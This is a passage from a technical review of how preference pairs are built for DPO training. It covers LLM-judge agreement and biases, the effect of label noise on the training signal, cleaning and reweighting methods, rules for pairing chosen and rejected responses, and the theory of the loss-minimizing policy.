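Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with each other 55% to 58% of the time. Random answers would agree 33% of the time. GPT-4 matched the students' majority vote on 68.6% of pairs. On reasoning questions, though, an expert who worked out the correct answers got results closer to the students' than to GPT-4's.

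Newer judges can still predict human choices poorly on a narrow subject. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tests judges against human verdicts on advertising in chatbot answers, again with ties allowed. Qwen3-8B, trained with DPO on some of these verdicts, beat all eight frontier models tested, none of which had this training. In one condition, its accuracy on held-out verdicts rose from 40.3% to only 47.9%.

Judges also disagree with each other, sometimes only about the size of an improvement. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared its training method with ordinary DPO on 80 questions, using a 7B model. A reward model gave the new method a win rate of 76.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 61.3%. Both ranked it above the three rival methods that Claude also judged.

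### Position, length and own-style bias

A judge that compares two responses may favor the one shown first. He et al. ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the scores. Randomizing the order requires fewer judgments, but it turns a consistent bias into random errors. Scoring each response separately avoids order bias.

Length is harder to handle because longer responses are often better. Kim and colleagues noticed that many very short responses were failed generations, but worried that always favoring the longer response would teach the model to be wordy. They kept a pair if the chosen response was longer than either the rejected one or a cutoff half a standard deviation below the average length. This rule could keep pairs with a concise chosen response and still remove most pairs in which the chosen response was a one-line failure.

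Judges may also favor writing that resembles their own. UltraFeedback could have this bias because GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the 17 generators. Cui and colleagues tried to limit the effect of style by including strong and weak models from the same families, so that similar styles would appear in good and bad responses. Another option is to use judges from several model families.

Using the same judge to label the training pairs and evaluate the trained model can also distort the evaluation, because the model can improve its score by learning that judge's biases. *SP^2DPO* (2026) uses different models for labelling and evaluation.

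*FairJudge* (2026) trains the judge itself with DPO. The chosen response is a stronger judge's verdict and the rejected response is the current judge's verdict on the same question. This can reduce the current judge's biases where the stronger judge doesn't share them, but it may also pass on the stronger judge's own biases.

### What wrong labels do to DPO

Suppose a labeller reverses 20 of 100 otherwise similar pairs. At the first training step, every pair has the same weight. Eighty pairs move the policy in the right direction and 20 move it in the wrong one, which leaves the signal of 60 correct pairs. If a fraction $e$ of the labels is reversed, the remaining signal is

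$$(1-e)-e = 1-2e$$

A labelling error rate of 10% leaves 80% of the signal, a rate of 30% leaves 40%, and a rate of 45% leaves 10%. At 50%, the labels contain no information about which response is better.

The weights soon stop being equal. As the policy learns the correct pattern, correctly labelled pairs lose weight and reversed pairs gain it. If $z$ is the difference in implicit reward between the better and worse responses, the net signal becomes proportional to

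$$(1-e)\,\sigma(-z)-e\,\sigma(z)=1-e-\sigma(z)$$

This is zero when $\sigma(z)=1-e$. With 20% errors, the loss stops pushing the responses apart at $z=\ln 4\approx 1.39$, while with perfect labels it never stops. The calculation assumes that the policy can't distinguish reversed pairs from correct ones, but a large model trained for several epochs may memorize individual reversed pairs.

Published error rates for preference labels are high enough to matter. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects estimates of 19% to 37% for people and 15% to 34% for AI judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and 21% to 37% for reward models on other tasks.

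They then tested the effect of errors on summarization and dialogue, using a T5 model with 770 million parameters. An 11B reward model supplied the "true" preferences, so they could control the error rate exactly. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of error lowered the win rate against the SFT model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. DPO still improved the model with 45% of the labels wrong but made it worse at 50%. The model is small and old, but the results fit the formula, which predicts that the labels carry some useful signal until half of them are wrong.

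Gao and colleagues also tried dropping pairs with small reward differences. When the labelling errors were mostly on such pairs, this improved the trained model even though it removed over half the data. Filtering did not help when the errors were spread at random. The filter used the true reward model, which developers don't have, so the benefit in practice is probably smaller.

### Removing, reversing and reweighting suspect pairs

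Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods by training Llama-3-8B with DPO on four datasets. Some methods used GPT-4o to find suspect labels. Others used a committee of six reward models, each of which voted against a label if it scored the rejected response higher. A separate reward model then scored the trained models' responses:

| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
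|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs that GPT-4o disputes | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Remove pairs that most of the committee disputes | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse pairs that most of the committee disputes | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove pairs that the whole committee disputes | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

Yeh and Li tested five ways of finding suspect pairs, and for each one they compared removing the pairs with reversing their labels. Removal gave a higher average reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons. One reason is that many suspect pairs have problems that reversal can't fix. When they read 50 suspect pairs from HelpSteer2, they found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. In other pairs, both responses were harmful.

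The last row of the table is a reason for caution. Removing only the pairs that the whole committee disputes roughly halved the reward on PKU-SafeRLHF, yet removing the larger set that most of it disputes, which includes those pairs, raised the reward. Label quality alone doesn't easily explain this, so differences between training runs may be large. The committee and the evaluator also both consisted of reward models and might share biases. GPT-4o's comparisons give some independent support for majority removal, since models trained after it won or tied 65% to 77% of the time.

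Another approach keeps every pair and changes the loss. As *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) explains, cDPO replaces certain labels with probabilities, while rDPO corrects the loss for an assumed error rate. If $\ell(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$ is the ordinary loss and $\epsilon$ the assumed error rate, rDPO uses

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(z)-\epsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

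If the assumed error rate is right and the errors are random, this equals, on average, the loss on correct labels. But it restores the lost signal by making each update larger, which also magnifies random variation. At a 40% error rate, the initial updates are five times as large as in ordinary DPO. In Yeh and Li's experiments without cleaning, rDPO produced a lower average reward than ordinary DPO on all four datasets.

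Cho and colleagues' method, PLC-DPO, uses the policy to find wrong labels. After a warm-up with ordinary DPO, it compares each pair's implicit reward margin with the recent average. A high margin suggests a correct label, a very low one suggests a reversed label, and one near the average may indicate a tie. Based on this evidence, the method mixes the ordinary DPO loss, a reversed loss and a loss that discourages large margins.

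Cho and colleagues reversed 5% to 30% of the UltraFeedback labels and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B. With 30% reversed, PLC-DPO had a 61.9% win rate on the 80 Vicuna questions against ordinary DPO trained on the original labels. ROPO, which combines an error-tolerant loss with filtering, had 56.9%, and the other four methods had 27% to 39%. These were single runs, and PLC-DPO scored higher with 20% errors than with 5%, so small differences are unreliable.

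Relying on the policy's own preferences could reinforce its mistakes. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, the method put 26.5% of its total weight on reversing labels, although Cho and colleagues had reversed only 5% of them. Some of the original labels were also wrong, but probably too few to be sure that all of this correction was justified.

### Recording the strength of a preference

A label can also record how strongly the labeller prefers one response. DPO with an offset uses score differences to measure this. SP^2DPO uses several language models to assess the difference between two responses, then sets a separate $\beta$ for each pair. But people may interpret a rating scale differently, and numerical scores can be noisy.

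Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, suggest asking an easier question. The labeller sees two preference pairs, which can have different prompts, and decides which contains the clearer preference. If $m_s$ is the implicit reward margin of the stronger pair and $m_w$ that of the weaker pair, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{PoP}}=-\log\sigma\big(m_s-\operatorname{clip}_{[0,10]}(m_w)\big)$$

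The clipping function keeps the second margin between 0 and 10. Training treats that margin as a fixed target, so it can't reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. A slowly updated copy of the policy supplies the target to keep it stable.

With Llama-3.2-3B, randomly sampled comparisons gave a length-controlled win rate of 14.2%, against 11.7% for ordinary DPO and 12.4% for DPO with margins taken from UltraFeedback's scores. Chittepu and colleagues derived the comparison labels from those same scores, so the labels added no information beyond them. The gain may come partly from how often the method trains on pairs with strong preferences, because random comparisons select these pairs more often and there were twice as many comparisons as original pairs.

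A second way of sampling comparisons gave every preference equal representation. It raised accuracy at predicting UltraFeedback's labels from 71.2% to 80.0%, but the win rate was only 12.3. Chittepu and colleagues think the model fitted weak, noisy preferences at the expense of strong ones. In a smaller test starting from 5,000 pairs, GPT-4.1-mini labelled the comparisons directly. This gave a win rate of 12.4, compared with 8.9 for ordinary DPO and 11.8 for DPO with margins from scores.

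### Does a stronger judge produce a better model?

A judge's benchmark score does not reliably predict the quality of the model trained on its labels. He et al. compared a Skywork reward model with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The reward model scored 94.3 on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better response, and Llama scored 84.0. Yet the model trained with DPO on Llama's labels was 1.4 points better on average than the one trained on the reward model's labels. He et al. conclude that the benchmark may undervalue judges that generate their scores as text.

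Even very small models can be useful labellers if pairs are weighted by the labeller's confidence. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained models of at most 0.5 billion parameters on 30% of a human-labelled dataset, then used them to label the rest. They multiplied each pair's DPO loss by $2\sigma(d)-1$, where $d$ is the difference between the labeller's scores for the two responses. If $\sigma(d)$ correctly estimates the chance that the label is right, this weight equals $1-2e$, where $e$ is the chance that the label is wrong, so a label no better than a coin toss gets no weight.

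On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, a 1.3B model trained this way did better than one trained with ordinary DPO on all the human labels. The small labeller may have smoothed out inconsistencies between individual people. The size of the advantage is uncertain because Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment once, measured success with a reward model, and compared models that had different SFT stages.

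Improving a judge should help most when its labels are poor. Reducing random errors from 40% to 30% doubles the initial signal, from 0.2 to 0.4, while reducing them from 10% to 5% raises it by only an eighth. This may help explain why using a larger LLaMA improved the judge-labelled pairs so much in the RLCD experiment, although the larger model also wrote the responses.

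## Choosing two responses from many samples

A reward model can score hundreds of responses to one prompt, but a preference pair holds only two. Five responses allow 10 possible pairs, and 200 allow 19,900. Most recipes keep one pair per prompt, so the pairing rule determines which of the policy's mistakes DPO trains against.

The table applies five rules to 16 responses. Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of the responses to a prompt, while $\sigma(\cdot)$ is still the function in the DPO loss. The last column assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution.

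| Rule | Chosen | Rejected | Pairs | Average score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best with worst | Highest score | Lowest score | 1 | $3.5\sigma$ |
| Best with random | Highest score | Any other response | 1 | $1.9\sigma$ |
| Best with middling | Highest score | Score nearest the average | 1 | $1.8\sigma$ |
| Top two with bottom two | Each of the two highest | Each of the two lowest | 4 | $3.1\sigma$ |
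| Every pair above a threshold | Higher score | Lower score | 0 to 120 | More than the threshold |

Pairing the best response with the worst is still a standard choice. *BEACON* (2025), a method for deciding how many responses to sample, uses this pairing in its baseline, which samples 16 responses per prompt and drops the prompt if all 16 scores are identical. The method itself starts with three responses and uses a statistical stopping rule to determine whether to sample more, up to 16.

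In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B agent to answer hard questions by searching the web. Their SFT model made several attempts at each task, and a judge scored them. They paired each of the top two attempts with each of the bottom two and dropped pairs with tied scores, which left about 21,000 pairs. DPO then added between 1.0 and 3.9 points on six benchmarks. They tried no other pairing rule, so the gain supports DPO on such tasks but not this rule in particular. Four pairs from one task reuse the same four attempts, so they carry less information than pairs from four separate tasks would.

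If a task has right and wrong answers, correctness can replace the ranking. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to judge actions on a computer screen from images taken before and after. It samples five verdicts on each action and pairs a correct one with up to two incorrect ones, without ranking the incorrect ones by difficulty. This turned 880 examples into 559 pairs. An example yields no pairs if all five verdicts are right or all are wrong, and a correct verdict may still come with a faulty explanation.

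### Early recipes and an early comparison

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) took the best of UltraFeedback's four responses as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected. It used a random response rather than always the lowest-scoring one to get more variety and make the training objective harder. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) instead sampled five responses from the model being trained and paired the best with the worst. The sentence-game pair came from a recipe of this kind, which later experiments often use as their baseline.

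Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, compared several rules directly. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from a Llama-2-7B SFT model and scored them with a 6.9B reward model. Their own method keeps every pair whose scores $r_i$ and $r_j$ satisfy

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i-r_j}{\tau}\right)>\eta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r_i-r_j>\tau\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

With $\tau=1$, setting $\eta$ to 0.90 requires a score difference of 2.20, and setting it to 0.80 requires 1.39. Developers can also use such a threshold to discard pairs from an existing dataset. The results below come from 10,300 prompts in HH-RLHF. They use the older version of AlpacaEval, which does not correct for length, and MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10.

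| Training data | Pairs | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 60.2 | 5.12 |
| Original labelled pairs | 10,300 | 65.3 | 5.26 |
| Best with random | 10,300 | 70.0 | 5.07 |
| Best with worst | 10,300 | 72.5 | 5.34 |
| Threshold, $\eta=0.90$ | 12,795 | 73.8 | 5.44 |
| Threshold, $\eta=0.85$ | 32,640 | 74.2 | 5.49 |
| Threshold, $\eta=0.80$ | 63,938 | 79.7 | 5.36 |

Pairing the best response with the worst beat pairing it with a random one by 2.5 points on AlpacaEval, less than the standard error of either score. On prompts from WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, random pairing was slightly ahead, 69.9 to 69.2. Pairing best with worst scored higher on MT-Bench both times, and models trained with random pairing fell below the SFT model. Khaki and colleagues suspect that random selection sometimes makes a good response the rejected one.

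Another of their experiments, which varied $\tau$ with $\eta$ fixed at 0.85, gives a rough idea of the noise in these results. By the formula above, $\tau=0.8$ then requires a score difference of 1.39, the same as $\eta=0.80$ with $\tau=1$. The two settings should therefore select nearly the same pairs, and the datasets are close in size, with 63,796 and 63,938 pairs. Yet the trained models scored 77.3 and 79.7 on AlpacaEval, a gap about as large as the one between pairing the best response with the worst and pairing it with a random one.

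The threshold method's lead over best-with-worst pairing also depends partly on the number of pairs. When Khaki and colleagues cut the $\eta=0.90$ dataset to 10,300 pairs, the model trained on it scored 5.37 on MT-Bench, against 5.34 for best-with-worst pairing. They conclude that their method still outperforms the others when the datasets are the same size, but a difference of 0.03 is too small to support that.

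### More samples can make worse pairs

Sampling more responses should give a better chosen response and a clearer contrast with the rejected one. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Finding the Sweet Spot* with Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They used the developers' instruction-tuned versions and also fine-tuned their own from the base models. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they sampled between 5 and 200 responses, scored them with ArmoRM, paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, and trained with DPO.

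Going from two responses to five helped all four models. Beyond five, the self-tuned Llama fluctuated, the self-tuned Mistral declined, and Mistral-Instruct improved slightly before falling. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a length-controlled win rate of 23.8 before DPO, has the most complete published results:

| Responses per prompt | Expected lowest score | Win rate, best with worst |
|---|---|---|
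| 2 | $\mu-0.56\sigma$ | 31.9 |
| 5 | $\mu-1.16\sigma$ | 45.2 |
| 20 | $\mu-1.87\sigma$ | 46.9 |
| 60 | $\mu-2.32\sigma$ | 43.0 |
| 200 | $\mu-2.75\sigma$ | 43.1 |
| 400 | $\mu-2.97\sigma$ | 42.0 |

The middle column is a calculation from order statistics, the theory of sorted random samples. If $n$ scores come from a normal distribution, the lowest is on average $c_n\sigma$ below the mean and the highest is $c_n\sigma$ above it, where

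$$c_n=n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function. The value of $c_n$ grows quickly at first and then very slowly. Going from 5 responses to 20 moves the lowest score by $0.7\sigma$, but going from 200 to 400 moves it by only $0.2\sigma$.

The chosen responses improve as $n$ increases, at least as measured by the reward model's scores. The decline after 20 responses therefore suggests that the rejected responses are hurting training.

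### Where to take the rejected response

To find out which part of the distribution works best, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and picked seven: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those nearest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. They trained each of the four models on each of the 21 possible pairings, producing 84 trained models.

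Pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu-2\sigma$ usually worked best. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 48.18 with this pairing, about 3 points higher than with the usual pairing of the best and worst of five responses, and 5 points higher than with the best and worst of 200. Pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu+\sigma$ gave only 34.63. No pairing left a model worse than it was before DPO.

They repeated 11 of the pairings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 responses per prompt:

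| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: near $\mu+2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| Near $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| Near $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Near $\mu$ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| Near $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| Near $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.4 | – |

Xiao and colleagues call taking the rejected response from $\mu-2\sigma$ the key to good results. But when the highest-scoring response is the chosen one, moving the rejected response from $\mu-2\sigma$ up to the average lowers the result by only 0.9 points, while moving it down to the lowest score lowers the result by 7.1. The results support not using the worst response or an above-average one as the rejected response, but they are much weaker evidence for any exact point in between. Researchers also dispute how much of the benefit comes from the quality of the chosen response and how much from its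 distance to the rejected one.

They also tried points beyond $2\sigma$ and found no benefit. With 200 responses, however, there is often no response that far from the mean. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 200 stays above $\mu-3\sigma$ for about three quarters of prompts. For those prompts, the lowest response is also the one nearest to both $\mu-3\sigma$ and $\mu-4\sigma$. The three datasets gave win rates of 44.1, 43.6 and 43.1, as one would expect from training three times on mostly the same pairs.

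### Reading the loss curves

Every pair starts with a loss of $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Xiao and colleagues tracked the loss on six datasets that all used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one. When the rejected response scored near $\mu+2\sigma$, the loss hardly fell, and they conclude that the model could not learn to tell two such similar responses apart. The loss fell further as the rejected response's score decreased, but the dataset with the lowest-scoring rejected responses, which reached the lowest loss, did not produce the best model.

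They interpret this as overfitting and offer a theoretical explanation. The score difference between the best and worst of $n$ responses is roughly $2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. They put this difference inside the logistic function of the DPO loss and argue that the loss saturates as $n$ grows, leaving little to learn.

The formula is only a rough guide at these sample sizes. It puts the lowest of five rewards at $\mu-1.79\sigma$ instead of $\mu-1.16\sigma$. A larger problem is that the DPO loss does not contain the reward model's scores, so any saturation has to come from training. If the worst response is obviously different from the best, the policy can learn to separate them quickly, and the pair's gradient weight then shrinks. This explanation fits the curves, but a low training loss doesn't prove overfitting, because the pairs may just be easy.

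### The worst of five as a stand-in

Xiao and colleagues conclude from these results that the chosen response should be the best of all $n$ responses, and the rejected response should be the worst of five picked at random from them. When $n = 5$, this is the usual method. As $n$ grows, the chosen response gets better while the rejected one stays about as bad.

With this rule, win rates rose for all four models as the number of responses increased from 5 to 200, except for a small drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100. With a Skywork reward model in place of ArmoRM, the same Llama model improved and then levelled off. DPO did not hurt its scores on four academic benchmarks. On grade-school maths, for example, it scored 75.1 before DPO, 76.9 with five responses and 77.3 with 200.

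By order statistics, the worst of five responses has an expected score of $\mu-1.16\sigma$, much nearer to $\mu-\sigma$ than to the $\mu-2\sigma$ that the rule is meant to approximate. It falls below $\mu-2\sigma$ for only about 11% of prompts. A developer who wanted an average of $\mu-2\sigma$ would need to take the worst of about 27. The rule probably works anyway because the exact position matters so little. In the experiment with 400 responses, rejected responses near $\mu-\sigma$ did almost as well as those near $\mu-2\sigma$, and the worst of five very rarely reaches the bottom extreme.

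The practical gain is harder to judge because it depends on the baseline. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Xiao and colleagues reached a score of 49.1 with rejected responses near $\mu-2\sigma$ among 400. They compare this with the 48.2 that Meng, Xia and Chen had reported for DPO with only five responses, a gain of 0.9 points from 80 times as many samples. Their own run of the five-response recipe reached 45.2, which makes the gain 3.9 points. The two groups' results for the same recipe differ by 3 points, about as much as the improvement from the better pairing at 200 responses.

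Changing the scorer may have had a larger effect than changing the rule. Meng and colleagues reached 40.3 with DPO on the same model when PairRM scored the five responses. They note that ArmoRM, a stronger scorer, gave much better results, and it probably scored the responses for the 48.2 result.

### Why the very lowest score misleads

Ordinary scoring noise cannot explain why the lowest-scoring of 200 responses works poorly as the rejected response. Suppose that true quality and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, and that errors account for half of the variance in scores. A response with a score $2.75\sigma$ below the mean is then, on average, about $1.4\sigma$ below the mean in quality. Its expected quality is still the lowest of the 200, and the lowest-scoring response from a larger sample would be even worse on average.

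The highest-scoring of many samples can be a poor choice if some kinds of response get much more erratic scores than others. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) studies this problem when many answers are sampled and only the highest-scoring one is kept. Suppose that correct answers have an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers, equally common, have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A correct answer usually scores higher than a wrong one. But 2.3% of wrong answers score above 4, compared with 0.13% of correct ones, so an answer above 4 is about 17 times as likely to be wrong as right. With enough samples, the highest score nearly always belongs to a wrong answer.

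*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same pattern in practice. The quality of the selected response rises with the number of samples and then falls, because a large set of samples includes atypical responses that the reward model cannot score reliably. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also warns that picking the top-scoring response can worsen exploitation of a flawed reward model.

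These works study the highest-scoring samples, but the same reasoning applies to the lowest-scoring ones. If good responses in an unusual format get erratic scores, some of them will get the lowest scores, and DPO will train the policy against them. This is how the correct "No answer" reply to the Zulu question became the rejected response, even with only five samples. With two hundred samples, the reward model has many more chances to make such an error.

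A second possibility is that the reward model is right and the response is terrible. Suppose that one response in 100 is cut off, stuck in a loop, or in the wrong language. The worst of five would be one of these broken responses for about 5% of prompts, and the worst of 200 for about 87%. With 200 samples, DPO would mostly train the policy to avoid a failure it rarely produces, and would do little to correct ordinary weaknesses such as a vague explanation or a missed instruction.

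Xiao and colleagues do not examine what the lowest-scoring responses contain, but broken text explains their results more easily than scoring errors do. Scoring errors should affect the highest-scoring responses too. Yet with 200 responses, and the rejected response near $\mu-2\sigma$, choosing the highest-scoring response (48.1) or the one near $\mu+2\sigma$ (48.2) made almost no difference. With 400, choosing the highest-scoring one was 1.6 points worse, which is much less than the 7 to 11 points lost by rejecting the lowest-scoring one. However, ArmoRM and the benchmark's judge may overrate the same kinds of response, which would hide errors among the highest-scoring responses.

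The DPO loss may add to the damage. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected response can dominate training, because changing a small probability has a large effect on its logarithm. If both responses become less likely, the lost probability has to go to other text, which may be unlike anything in the dataset. When the rejected response is broken text that the policy can easily make less likely, training can reduce the loss without making the chosen response more likely.

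Some evidence from mathematics also favors rejected responses with moderate rewards. *TPO* (2024) trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct with DPO on correct solutions paired with incorrect ones from different parts of the reward range. Incorrect solutions with moderate rewards worked best. Those with high rewards were harder to learn from because they differed less from the correct solutions.

### Spreading out the rejected responses

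The lowest-scoring responses to a prompt may all fail in the same way, so *AMPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) selects rejected responses for variety as well as low scores. It samples 32 responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and uses a loss that contrasts the best response with several rejected ones at once. One version of the method rejects the lowest-scoring responses overall. Another groups the responses by meaning, using vector embeddings, and rejects the lowest-scoring response in each group.

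The version that rejected the lowest-scoring responses overall reached a length-controlled win rate of 50.8%, and the clustered version reached 52.4%. A model trained on single pairs of the best and worst responses reached 47.6%, but it used a different loss, so only the 1.6-point difference between the first two can be attributed to variety. The group loss also uses no reference model, so variety might help less under standard DPO.

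Elaborate selection can also take much longer without consistently improving results. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, sampled responses from the current policy throughout training and compared random pairs with actively selected ones. The active method picked prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then pairs with a large implicit reward margin, before collecting any labels. It gave no consistent improvement in win rate on models of up to 7B parameters, although each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some collapses. On a harmlessness task with one reward model, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks under random selection, with huge variation between runs, but lost nothing under active selection. Oh and colleagues did not test selection by external scores, so their results don't contradict the case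 against pairing the best response with the worst. Their results do show that new selection rules should be compared with random selection.

### What a chosen-or-rejected label leaves out

Standard DPO uses the scores only to decide which response in a pair is better, whatever rule selected the pair. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give two examples of the information this discards in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*. In the first, two responses score 9 and 8 out of 10. The policy that best fits this single pair always writes the higher-scoring response and never the other, even though the other is nearly as good.

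In the other example, three responses score 9, 1 and 0, and the dataset contains two pairs, 9 over 0 and 1 over 0. A policy fits both pairs perfectly if it never writes the response that scores 0. It can divide its probability between the other two in any way, including always writing the one that scores 1. Pairing each of the top two responses with each of the bottom two has the same problem, because none of the four pairs compares the top two with each other. If only one attempt at a task succeeded, the second-best attempt is a failure, but DPO still treats it as chosen.

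Zhang and colleagues put the scores back by writing them into the prompt. They turn each pair into two. One copy has an instruction to generate a response with the chosen response's score, and its labels stay the same. The other asks for the rejected response's score, and its labels are reversed. For the responses that score 9 and 8, the first response wins when the prompt asks for a 9 and the second wins when it asks for an 8. Formally, if the prompt asks for a score $g$ and a response $y$ has the score $r(x,y)$, the response earns

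$$R(x,y,g)=-\big(g-r(x,y)\big)^2$$

This value is zero when the response has the requested score and negative otherwise. DPO can train on the doubled dataset without changing the loss. After training, every prompt specifies the maximum score, such as 10.

The reversed copies keep the policy from unlearning good responses that were rejected, and the scores let it distinguish a chosen response rated 9 from one rated 1. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to UltraFeedback with six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They report large gains on chat benchmarks over both the original models and versions trained with ordinary DPO. Further tests indicate that doubling the number of pairs does not fully explain the gains.

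The method depends on scores that mean the same thing for every prompt. If a judge gives an 8 to both a mediocre poem and an excellent proof, the instruction to write an 8 is ambiguous. Asking for a 10 also requires the policy to extrapolate when few training responses earned that score. The policy's responses will also reflect the judge's biases, because the judge's scores define what counts as a 10.

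## The quality of the chosen response and the size of the gap

A developer can strengthen a preference pair by finding a better chosen response or a worse rejected one. It is hard to tell which helps more, because a better chosen response also widens the gap between the two. Two groups tried to separate these effects in 2025. Pan and colleagues concluded that the result depends largely on the quality of the chosen response and much less on the rejected one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues, in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, concluded that the gap can be enough, so training on two weak responses can improve a model that already writes better than either.

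### The policy that minimizes the loss

Pan and colleagues begin with the policy that would minimize the DPO loss given unlimited data. For a single prompt, let $\pi_w(y)$ be the share of pairs in which $y$ is the chosen response, and $\pi_l(y)$ the share in which it is the rejected one. They assume that the two responses in a pair are independent of each other. Pairs with $a$ chosen over $b$ then occur at a rate of $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$, and pairs with $b$ chosen over $a$ at a rate of $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. The loss on these pairs is lowest when the policy's implicit rewards imply the same odds:

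$$e^{\beta[h(a)-h(b)]}=\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)}$$

Here $h$ is again the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. A policy meets this condition for every two responses if

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

So DPO favors responses that are more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, whatever their true quality. The formula holds even if the preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

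Pan and colleagues infer from the formula for the best policy that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve, and they consider it unreasonable to expect a policy much better than those responses. If $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and the best policy is exactly $\pi_w$, the distribution of chosen responses. But their experiments use $\beta=0.1$, which makes the exponent $1/\beta$ equal to 10.

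Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: a good one worth 10 points, a middling one worth 5, and a bad one worth 0.

| Distribution | Good | Middling | Bad | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model and rejected responses | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Chosen responses | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.5 |
| Best policy, $\beta=1$ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.5 |
| Best policy, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.025 | 7.9 |
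| Best policy, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 10.0 |

The good response is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, the middling one is equally common in both, and the bad one is a third as common. At $\beta=0.5$ the formula squares these ratios, giving 4, 1 and 1/9, and the resulting policy's responses are better on average than the chosen ones. At $\beta=0.1$ the policy almost always writes the good response. The average quality of the chosen responses therefore doesn't limit the policy's average quality.

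The formula allows the policy to improve even when the chosen responses are worse than its own. Suppose the reference model writes the three responses with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, for an average quality of 6.5. The chosen responses come from a weaker model, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and an average of 4.5. The rejected ones come from a still weaker model, with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 and an average of 3.0. At $\beta=1$, the best policy has probabilities of about 0.54, 0.42 and 0.04, and its average of 7.5 is higher than all three. The theorem used to argue for chosen quality therefore also implies that a gap between weak responses can help. Real training uses a limited number of pairs and stops well short of this optimum, so it may not produce the improvement that the loss allows.

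Pan and colleagues use the same formula to argue that the exact choice of rejected responses often matters little. If the chosen responses are almost never gibberish or in the wrong language, then $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is close to zero for both kinds of failure, and replacing some rejected responses of one kind with the other hardly changes the best policy. The argument doesn't cover replacing ordinary mistakes with these failures, because ordinary mistakes also occur among the chosen responses, and the policy needs rejected examples of them to learn to avoid them.

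### Responses outside the data, and rejected responses from the policy

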